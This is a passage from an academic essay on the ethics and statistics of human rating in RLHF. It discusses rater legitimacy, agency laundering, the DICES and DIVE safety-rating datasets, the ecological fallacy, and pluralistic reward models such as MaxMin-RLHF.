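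This shows that authority is possible, but the comparison also shows that raters normally lack independence. An agency is independent to the extent that the government cannot easily dismiss its members or rewrite its mandate after an unwelcome decision. A developer can end a rater's contract, change the instructions or commission a new batch of ratings from someone else. Its raters would be at arm's length only if it limited its own power to do each of these things.

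Some philosophers doubt that RLHF can confer legitimacy. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that RLHF can look like a democratic process without being one, and that public input is not enough to make a powerful system's outputs legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, think that this misunderstands the method. They treat RLHF as a technique for building values into a system, and the choice of values as a separate problem that experts or the affected public could solve. They are right about the technique, since the Bradley-Terry formula does not include who made each comparison. But Schuster and Kilov's criticism still applies to a developer that hires its own raters and writes their instructions, because that developer is choosing the values as well as building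 them in.

### Claiming one role and using another

Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's public account of its process does not match the process. He worries most about a developer that advertises independent evidence or public authority while keeping much of the control that goes with the first role. That developer can say it trusted the experts or deferred to the people's representatives, which makes the raters appear partly responsible for a harmful output even though nearly all of the responsibility remains with the developer.

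He compares this to agency laundering, a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). By their definition, a person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for some matter, brings in another person, body or process that helps to cause the outcome, and credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. This must also hide how much of the outcome she caused herself, so that she fails to account properly for what happened.

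Their main example is a head of department who wants to abolish a subject without angering the colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided. In a second version, she also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but she delegates because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. Here she launders nothing, because she only has to account for handing over the decision, and she can do that honestly.

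A developer would be acting like the first head of department if it kept only raters who agree with its researchers, then answered a complaint about the slur in the song by saying that a diverse group had found the output acceptable. It would be acting like the second if it drew raters by lot and promised to follow their verdict, even if it had correctly guessed what they would say. The test is whether people who object can still find out who made the decision and why. Rubel and colleagues add that someone can launder her agency even when the decision is defensible, so a developer could not answer a charge of laundering by showing that the output was harmless.

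Rubel and colleagues found a commercial example of laundering at Uber. The company's app urged drivers to work at times when it predicted higher fares. Its chief executive said that the market set the price, but Uber itself had defined the periods of higher pay and used them to bring drivers onto the road. The app also reminded drivers of their own earnings goals, but Rubel and colleagues do not count these reminders as laundering because the company was open about what it was doing. If a developer chose its raters and wrote the standard they applied, its claim that "our raters set the standard" may leave out as much as Uber's did.

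This charge also does not apply to InstructGPT, because its researchers openly acknowledged their own part in setting its preferences. A reader of their paper would not mistake the contractors for representatives of the public. Coyne describes misattribution as a risk but does not name a developer that has shifted blame onto its raters. The risk is greatest when a company trains on a dataset that others collected. Researchers may collect the data as evidence and describe it accurately, but the company may then present its model as one that people around the world helped to shape.

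### When there is nothing for ratings to be evidence of

Ratings can be evidence only if there is something for them to be evidence of. Whether there is, on moral questions, is a matter for metaethics, the study of whether moral claims can be true and what would make them so. Coyne thinks the choice of role depends mainly on what kind of standard applies to the question. Whether a dose of medicine is safe doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so ratings can be evidence of the fact. What counts as offensive in a community depends on its members' attitudes, and ratings can be evidence of those. On other questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither kind of standard settles the answer. He says the evidence role is inappropriate for these questions, which leaves the designers' own judgment or the raters' authority.

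This matters because one popular argument for large and varied pools treats ratings as evidence of the right answer. The argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of raters, $n$, answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

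where $k$ is the number of raters who answer correctly and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ people out of $n$. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more raters makes it worse. The raters must also judge independently. A hundred people who all took their view from the same source would be worth little more than one.

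Steingrüber and Baum think that these assumptions almost never hold in real cases, although mathematicians have found weaker versions that sometimes do. They add that the theorem could also be used to support a panel of only moral experts, so it gives no special support to asking the public. The theorem also requires the question to have an objectively right answer.

That last requirement is hard to reconcile with a common reason for consulting people. Steingrüber and Baum argue that reasonable disagreement leaves everyone uncertain about which values are right, whether any are, whether a single set holds for everybody, and how anyone could find out. If a developer could prove that its values were correct, the proof would justify them. Since it can't, supporters of democratic alignment hope to justify the values politically, by giving those affected a say. Someone who starts from this uncertainty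 and then appeals to the theorem is assuming that a right answer exists after saying that nobody knows whether one does.

Someone could perhaps hold both ideas as a hedge. If there is a right answer, a competent and independent crowd will tend to find it, and if there is none, the procedure was at least fair. Coyne mentions a similar combination in the work of the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to obey juries both because juries track the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But the hedge still requires evidence that raters are right more often than not, and it is hard to see where that would come from. Schuster and Kilov point out that when two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show which of them was right, while moral disagreements often have no such test.

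Without an independent standard, two arguments for diverse raters remain. A developer may want to know what different people prefer, or it may think that those people are entitled to decide. These arguments lead to different designs, and Coyne's treatment of offensiveness shows why the distinction matters. He classes a question about offensive words in songs as one that gathers evidence about opinion. But if a survey finds that 25% of people object to a lyric, the developer still needs a rule about how much offence is too much before it can decide whether its chatbot should repeat the lyric. Under Coyne's classification, that rule is for the designers or for raters with authority to set. A developer can therefore do an excellent job of surveying what people find offensive and still keep the whole decision about what the model may say.

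Coyne mainly recommends replacing the single general rating with separate processes for separate questions. Doctors might check dosages, representative panels might report what people find offensive, the company might set the tone, and citizens with binding powers might decide politically controversial questions. His example of a controversial question is whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 American presidential election. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks that deciding whether to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Some people who support separate processes will still object to a vote on whether a chatbot may state a fact.

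Dividing up the questions also means someone must decide how much each answer counts when the answers conflict, as when many people find the most helpful reply offensive. Coyne replies that every reward model already contains such a weighting, and that designers can also ask whether the weighting calls for their own judgment, evidence or authority, but he does not say which. Whoever sets the weights could cancel much of what the raters decided, so a developer that gave raters authority over offensiveness but kept the weights for itself would have given them less control than it seemed.

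### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Coyne also gives reasons for developers to keep authority. They own their systems, and their reputation and perhaps even their right of free speech are at stake in how those systems talk to users. He thinks this is a fairly strong reason to defer to the designers' judgment on style and helpfulness, and to some extent on everything else. If a company prefers its chatbot to sound formal, people outside the company have no standing to object. The argument weakens as the effects on other people grow, and Coyne says it would be more responsible to seek binding input from the community on political controversy.

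His other reason is accountability. When raters only extend the designers' judgment, the designers are responsible for the result. When raters provide evidence or have authority, the designers have grounds not to interfere, and the more they defer, the greater the danger that nobody will be responsible for a harmful output. This worry is serious when raters are chosen by lot, since they may be anonymous, may serve for a single afternoon, and cannot be voted out. But the second head of department shows that delegating a decision need not hide who is responsible for what. A developer could let a panel decide whether its chatbot may quote slurs and still answer publicly for setting up the panel, for the limits it placed on the panel's powers, and for any harm it should have foreseen.

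Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues more broadly against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He objects that there is no demand for legitimacy for such participation to meet, and that it overlaps with existing forms of government. He also argues that it uses many resources, which leads to injustice, and that it is morally short-sighted, so the public would overlook some things and create new moral problems. Finally, he thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already carry out collective decisions.

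The objection about legitimacy has more force against some uses of AI than others. Schuster and Kilov think AI needs public justification once it operates at a scale that amounts to a form of government, and they have in mind systems that help to sentence suspects or allocate medical resources. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for democratic alignment is that a system's values can coerce its users. They say its supporters would need to show that this coercion happens, that it is illegitimate, that a democratic process would fix it, and that leaving the choice to experts could not. A user who dislikes one chatbot's policy on song lyrics can switch to another, so it is hard to call her coerced. She would have a stronger complaint if one company supplied every chatbot, or if a public office made her use this one.

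Public participation may overlap with government, since legislatures can regulate AI, but they are unlikely to rule on individual lyrics, and somebody will have to. The objection about resources applies more to long public meetings than to rating, which takes little time and which developers usually pay for. Payment has some moral value because it eases the burden on people who could not afford to take part for nothing. A panel that met Coyne's conditions, however, would cost much more than an ordinary rating pool. A majority could also be short-sighted, and could well vote to allow a slur that is never directed at its own members. A team of designers could allow it too, so Himmelreich's objection favours designers only if they are less likely than the public to overlook such things.

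Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describing eight common arguments against democratizing AI as initially plausible misconceptions. They grant that democratizing AI may still have drawbacks, and they note that people disagree about what "democratizing" means. Some supporters of participation hold views close to Himmelreich's last objection. Birhane and colleagues also deny that exercises run by private companies can replace democratic politics, and a critic of participation-washing could accept much of Himmelreich's case against relying on rating pools to make AI democratic.

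Developers can also make the decision but leave it open to challenge. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to contest decisions collectively, to protect against those that are mistaken, arbitrary or exclusionary. In the case of the song, the company would set the policy and remain responsible for it. The people the slur refers to could challenge the policy and demand a reasoned answer, whether or not any of them had worked as a rater.

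## Whether raters from a group speak for it: DICES and studies of demographic labels

Suppose the company with the song policy pays some members of the group that the slur refers to, and most of them rate the reply as offensive. The company might announce that the group objects to the lyric, or even that the group had a say in the policy. Either announcement would treat the answers of a few dozen paid raters as the position of many more people who rated nothing. Whether ratings can support such claims depends partly on evidence, much of which comes from DICES and reanalyses of it.

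### What DICES records

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released two sets of short conversations between a chatbot and people instructed to provoke it into an unsafe reply. Raters then judged the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the United States and India | 123, all in the United States |
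| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123, or 104 after the removals |
| Conversations each rater judged | Some | All |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, which is too few to show how opinion divides within a group. For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They kept 104 raters: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (of Latin American origin), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The sample is diverse but does not match the proportions of the American population.

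The safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters answered yes, no or unsure. If a rater answered yes to any question, the researchers counted that rater as calling the whole conversation unsafe, so two raters could count as agreeing when one objected to a slur and the other to a false claim. Under this rule, just over 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 were "safe" and 33% "unsafe".

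Aroyo and colleagues wanted to measure how judgments of safety vary. They chose the word "diversity" over "bias" because they did not want to assume that differences between raters are faults to remove. They used demographic traits as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Unlike PRISM's creators, they never call their dataset participatory. They come closest when they hope that raters and experts will "co-create" a notion of truth in later research, but this gives raters no power.

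The consent form makes clear to raters that the study's purposes include developing Google's products and that Google may use and share their de-identified ratings for any purpose. It also states that Google has no obligation to use raters' "Feedback", meaning their comments about its products, which the form treats separately from ratings. The charge of participation-washing therefore doesn't apply to DICES itself, but it could apply to a company that trained a model on DICES and then claimed that the raters' groups had shaped the model.

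### How much the groups differed

In one of the conversations, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. But seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the reply unsafe, and nine White raters did.

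They chose that conversation as an illustration, and the differences across the whole dataset are smaller and harder to pin down. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked at whether raters in DICES-350 agreed more with their own group than with everyone else. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed between pairs of raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect if each rater had scattered the same answers at random over the conversations. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. They then divided agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders, and called the result the group association index. An index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

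To check whether an index could be due to chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated it after each shuffle. Age alone and gender alone made no significant difference. Latine raters stood out, with an index of 1.14, and so did several groups defined by both ethnicity and gender.

| Raters in DICES-350 | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
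|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Only the index for White men remained significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. These nine men agreed largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, which Prabhakaran and colleagues take as a sign that the label covers subgroups with different views. Even the Latine women, who agreed with each other most, were much closer to chance than to unanimity. Alpha may understate agreement because it may overcorrect for how common "safe" answers are. The other measures the researchers tried gave much higher agreement.

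Homan and colleagues studied both DICES sets together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used multilevel models, which allow for the fact that some people are stricter than others and some conversations are worse than others. In simplified form, the tendency of rater $i$ to call conversation $j$ unsafe is

$$Q_{ij} = a + u_i + v_j + \beta_1 X_{1i} + \dots + \beta_k X_{ki} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

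Here $a$ is a common starting level, $u_i$ is the rater's own strictness, $v_j$ is how bad the conversation is, each $X$ records a trait such as being a woman, each $\beta$ is the effect of that trait, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. In a further version, the effect of one trait could depend on another, so being a woman could have a different effect among Asian raters than among White raters.

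Ethnicity by itself had no clear effect. The researchers estimated an 89% probability that women and men rate differently at all, but only a 38% probability that the difference is large. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. A single "Asian" category would hide this difference. The models had no separate term for country, so some of the apparent effect of South Asian ethnicity may be a difference between India and the United States.

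Some of the most striking estimates depend on very few people. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. The dataset has only ten Indigenous raters, and the category includes American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The researchers also estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but plausible values ranged from 0.79, which would mean they were less likely to do so, to 15.71.

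The findings on age are inconsistent. Homan and colleagues call age a strong predictor, but they write in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age on agreement in DICES-350. They count 42 of its 104 raters in the oldest group, whereas Aroyo and colleagues count 27. Until these discrepancies are resolved, DICES provides little evidence that one generation is stricter than another.

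The traits that matter also vary by task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same index to D3, a set of social media comments that more than 4,000 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. Age did matter in D3. People aged 18 to 30 agreed slightly more with each other than with other raters, and people aged 30 to 50 agreed less. Raters over 50 in China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.23, far above any group in DICES-350.

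### Larger numbers and small gaps

Google's researchers later applied the same approach to images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the images models generated from them. The researchers recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each rater scored about 50 images on a five-point scale, mainly for how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers favored images that had already divided raters trained in safety policy, so DIVE probably contains more disagreement than an ordinary set of images would.

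They report differences as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. For harm to the raters themselves, the probability was 0.57 for Black raters over White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups. It was 0.55 for women over men and 0.503 for Generation Z over Generation X. All of these results were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 responses even a tiny difference can be significant, and the difference between the two generations is far too small to matter.

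Narrower groups sometimes had a higher association index. The index was 1.39 for Black raters in Generation Z, compared with 1.12 for all Black raters, although several other narrow groups were below 1. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that demographic traits are a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. These traits can help show that viewpoints differ by group, but they are not a reliable guide to what a particular person thinks.

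### The ecological fallacy

A real difference between groups may not help anyone guess how an individual rated a reply. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men rate a reply unsafe. A large survey would easily detect this gap. But the best guess for any one woman is "safe", because 70% of women chose it, and the best guess for any one man is also "safe". With equal numbers of women and men, these guesses are right 75% of the time, whether or not the guesser knows each person's gender.

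The example also helps to interpret DIVE's figures. If we pick one woman and one man at random, only the woman rates the reply unsafe 24% of the time, only the man does 14% of the time, and they agree 62% of the time. Counting each agreement as half a win for each gives $0.24 + 0.31 = 0.55$, the same as DIVE's figure for women over men. DIVE used a five-point scale, so its ratings may follow a different pattern, but a probability of 0.55 describes a gap of roughly this size.

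The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. A developer commits it by reading that women are more likely to object and concluding that a particular woman objects. In this example, that conclusion would be wrong 70% of the time.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much demographic information improves predictions of individual annotators' judgments. They used about 112,000 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, trained on that person's own judgments. A second model added a component shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For a third, they kept these shared components but assigned people to the groups at random, which removed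 any real demographic information.

They scored predictions out of 100, giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. For women, the scores were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was significant, for gender or any other trait.

It was hard for demographics to improve the predictions in this test, because the models had already learned from each person's own ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can still help predict a person's ratings when nothing else is known about them. They add that combinations of traits might work better than single ones, and that groups might matter more if the comments were about those groups.

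In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by predicting the ratings of people whose ratings were not in the training data. They trained a language model on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety, taking the safety ratings from DICES-350. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

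When the model had already seen a rater's other judgments, demographic traits improved its predictions somewhat. The rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding traits to the number made no substantial difference. For new raters, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The researchers traced the gain for familiar raters mainly to people with an unusual combination of traits. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those traits identify her, and the model learns her habits rather than those of Hispanic women.

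The safety task had only 104 raters, so it could be tested on few new people. But the pattern was the same across all five tasks, and it fits the arithmetic in the example above. It doesn't contradict DIVE or the analyses of DICES, because a small difference between averages can easily occur alongside a failure to predict individuals.

### Resembling people and acting for them

Saying that a rater represents her group can mean that the group differs from others on average, that her rating reveals what the group thinks, or that she is entitled to speak for it.

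The averages differ for some groups on some tasks, usually by a modest amount. Data can also test how well members' ratings reveal their group's view, which depends on how many members a researcher asks. If 70% of a group find a reply unsafe, one member chosen at random has a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority. The majority among 23 randomly chosen members will match the group's majority about 98% of the time, but the percentage of them who find the reply unsafe has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. DICES did not choose its 23 Black raters at random from Black Americans, so the real uncertainty is larger than this calculation allows.

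No amount of such data can show that a rater has the authority to speak for her group. If every member of a group held the same opinion, a researcher could learn it by asking any one of them, but that person would still have no mandate to accept a compromise on behalf of the others. A union negotiator may disagree with many of the workers she represents and can still bargain for them, because they chose her and can replace her.

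The political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew this distinction in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In what she called descriptive representation, a person or body stands for others by resembling them, as a map stands for a piece of land. A parliament that matches the population by age and sex represents it in this sense. Acting for others, by contrast, requires a representative to pursue their interests and respond to what they want. Pitkin observed that people can answer only for what they have done, not for what they are, so resemblance alone does not make a representative accountable.

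DICES's raters resembled their groups to some extent, but the study gave them no way to act for anyone else. Each rater judged the conversations for herself, answering safety questions about the conversation, not about what other members of her group would think. She reported her demographic traits only after she had finished rating. The consent form also required raters to keep everything Google told them during the study confidential for up to five years. A rater who showed the lynching conversation to people at her church to ask what they thought would have broken the agreement. Confidentiality is a normal condition for a research study, but it rules out the consultation that acting for a group would require.

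DIVE comes slightly closer by also asking raters how harmful others would find an image. Raters gave higher harm scores for others' reactions than for their own. But the question did not specify which others, and answers differed less between groups. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 for their own reactions and 0.53 for others'.

Some of the groups could not have appointed a spokesperson even if Google had invited them to. Homan and colleagues' category "Other" consists of four people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, two who preferred not to state their ethnicity and one who chose "other". The researchers merged them to protect their anonymity, so the group exists only in the dataset. They estimated that its members were 2.6 times as likely as White raters to choose an answer other than "safe". The Māori annotators of Te Reo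 recordings, by contrast, belonged to a community that existed before the project and could set rules for it.

Pitkin's distinction also raises a problem for Coyne's proposal for raters with authority. He requires a random or representative sample and the developer's consent, so the raters would have a mandate from the company but not from the people they resemble. Coyne could reply that a jury has no such mandate either, and that people accept its verdict because anyone might have been called to serve. That is a reasonable defence of a panel drawn from the whole public, but it doesn't justify treating the panel's two or three Indigenous members as delegates for Indigenous people.

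### Why it may still matter who rates

Group differences can matter even when demographics predict individual ratings poorly. Suppose women are ten percentage points more likely than men to find a reply offensive. If a developer has a million women among its users, the reply would offend 100,000 more of them than it would expect from men's ratings alone. That gives the developer a reason to change the reply, even if it doesn't know which women object.

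Group membership may also matter most in particular cases, where averaging over many items can hide its effect. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a finding by Goyal and colleagues that people from certain groups, including LGBTQ people, tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic. The lynching conversation fits this pattern. Only 36% of White raters called it unsafe, so a pool of White raters alone might have passed it, though most of the Asian, Latine and multiracial raters objected too. Most comments in the 2023 toxicity experiment were not chosen to test this pattern, so its null result is weak evidence against the idea that affected people notice harms others miss.

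DICES gives some reason to doubt that a diverse pool will catch what experts overlook. In-house experts also judged the 350 conversations. They called 30% of them unsafe when most raters had called them safe, while most raters called only 4%, or about 14 conversations, unsafe when the experts had called them safe. The experts may have applied company policy more strictly, and a majority vote can hide a minority who saw a problem. The 23 Black raters in the pool of 104, for example, could not form a majority on their own, so whether affected raters can catch harms that others miss depends partly on how the developer combines their answers.

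A developer also can't study a group once and reuse the results. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, a forerunner of DIVE with 630 raters, found that groups disagreed about images in different ways than researchers had documented for text. These disagreements also varied with the type of harm, and the diverse raters' judgments differed substantially from those of raters trained in safety policy.

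Because demographics predict a person's ratings poorly, developers have a reason to ask people directly. If age, gender, race and education revealed how someone would rate a reply, a developer could simulate raters from census tables. Orlikowski and colleagues' results count against this, because a person's demographic profile does very little to help a language model predict her judgments. A developer that wants to know what people in a group think will have to recruit a good number of them. This need not be expensive for a large company. DIVE's 637 raters were each paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $14,300 in total.

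### Keeping disagreement for its own sake

In the arguments so far, disagreement is useful because it helps developers find harms or measure opinion. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that researchers should treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They mean legitimate disagreement between annotators, which they call "human label variation", and not mistakes such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. They argue that researchers first treated this variation as noise and then as a signal that could improve a model.

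Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure annotation error. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers recruit annotators who reflect the target population, giving DICES as an example, and publish each person's ratings instead of an average. They also want developers to collect scores and written evaluations as well as choices between two answers.

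Most of the benefits Xu and colleagues list for these measures are practical, such as greater transparency and models that reflect more people's preferences. These benefits are a reason to keep variation as a signal, but they would not persuade a developer to keep it when it brought no benefit. The claim needs a moral premise to cover that case, perhaps that replacing someone's sincere judgment with the majority's fails to respect that person. Many people would accept some version of this premise, but Xu and colleagues do not argue for it at length in their short position paper.

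Sincere dissent is difficult to separate from carelessness in practice, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. To find careless raters, the DICES team looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave the same answer to everything, and Homan and colleagues also mention raters who disagreed with the others unusually often. The team then checked manually, so disagreement alone did not disqualify anyone. But 14 of the 19 people they removed from DICES-350 were men, and they removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers do not show that the filter was unfair, but even a project designed to preserve disagreement has to decide whose disagreement counts, and the DICES raters took no part in that decision.

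Xu and colleagues accept that some decisions need a single outcome, and suggest that developers handle these as courts do. A court rules by majority vote but also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can use. An AI system could similarly give one answer and record the views that lost. This would be better than a single label with no trace of the minority. However, a court must count a dissenting judge's vote, and she explains her reasons under her own name. DICES stores a dissenting rater's answer under an anonymous number, and a developer that trains on the majority label doesn't have to read it.

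## What pluralistic reward models do with disagreement among raters

A developer that reads the dissenting ratings still has to decide what its model should do when raters disagree. The usual reward model averages their choices. Since about 2022, researchers have built pluralistic reward models that keep the differences between groups or individuals and use them in training. These models can change the answer a user sees, sometimes to one that a minority prefers and that would have lost under averaging. Someone also has to decide how to divide people into groups and how much each group should count.

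### What averaging does with a minority

If 70% of raters prefer output 1 to output 2, the Bradley-Terry formula gives output 1 a reward advantage, $d$, of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. This single number does not represent the preference of the other 30% separately.

The next stage of training can reduce the minority's influence further. In the ideal case, the finished language model produces the two outputs with odds of

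$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, e^{d/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. If the two outputs were equally likely at the start and $\beta$ is 1, the model produces output 1 seven times for every three times it produces output 2, which matches the raters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it produces output 1 about 4,800 times as often. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a low value turns a 70% majority into a near-certainty.

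With more than two outputs, averaging can favor a compromise over the majority's first choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every output, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank output 1 first, output 2 second and output 3 last, while the other 40 rank output 2 first, output 3 second and output 1 last. Output 1 beats each alternative for 60% of raters, so it scores 60%. Output 2 beats output 1 for 40% of raters and output 3 for all of them, so it scores 70% and ranks first.

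Many developers first replace the raters' answers to each comparison with the majority's answer, which looks like routine data cleaning but changes the result in this example. Training then ranks outputs by how many comparisons they win, and output 1 wins both of its comparisons.

The mix of outputs being compared can also change which output scores highest. Under the Borda count, if the language model wrote four paraphrases of output 1 that raters liked equally, each would score 54% and output 2 would fall to 52%. Real reward models have a further weakness because they must score every output with the same set of parameters. Researchers have proved that such a model can score one output below another even when every rater prefers the first.

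### Raising the score of the worst-off group

A single reward model tends to serve a group worse when the group's preferences are unusual and its share of the ratings is small. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on this shortfall and proposes a two-stage method to avoid it.

The first stage sorts raters into groups by their choices, without using demographic labels. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits each model to the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

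In the second stage, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group that gets the lowest expected reward from the current language model, and adjusts the language model to please that group. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, and KL is the average of the log-ratio that ordinary RLHF also penalises. The inner minimum selects the worst-off group, and the outer maximum raises that group's reward as far as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues took this rule from egalitarian social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does.

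The researchers first used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. By varying the ratio between the groups, they showed how a single reward model fails as the minority shrinks.

| Majority to minority in the training data | Accuracy in predicting the majority | Accuracy in predicting the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
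| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority was only twice as large, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. The researchers then used such reward models to train a language model with seven billion parameters. After training on the ten-to-one mix, its answers beat the original model's 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% of the time by the minority's. With the max-min method, the figures were 57.5% and 60%, so the minority gained without any loss to the majority.

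These results come from a first demonstration in 2024. GPT-4 also judged the answers, on only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about ±14 points. A smaller test used film reviews, with 80% of the simulated raters wanting positive text and 20% wanting short text. The single reward model led to text that was positive but long, while the max-min method led to text that was both positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so this test shows that averaging may ignore a preference that would have been easy to satisfy. It provides little evidence about cases where one group can get what it wants only at the other's expense.

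Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the same idea to direct preference optimization, which does without a separate reward model. Their method minimises the largest loss in any group:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{g} \; L(\pi, D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, and the loss $L$ is high when the language model fails to favor the answers that group chose. Each group has a weight, and when the model does badly on a group's comparisons, the algorithm raises that group's weight so that it has more effect on the next adjustment. The developer supplies the groups, and each prompt includes the group's name, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently.

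Ramesh and colleagues tested this on a two-billion-parameter model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. But for each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as chosen and another answer, picked at random, as rejected. The method therefore protected Egypt as a group, but the data already excluded Egyptians who disagreed with most of their compatriots.

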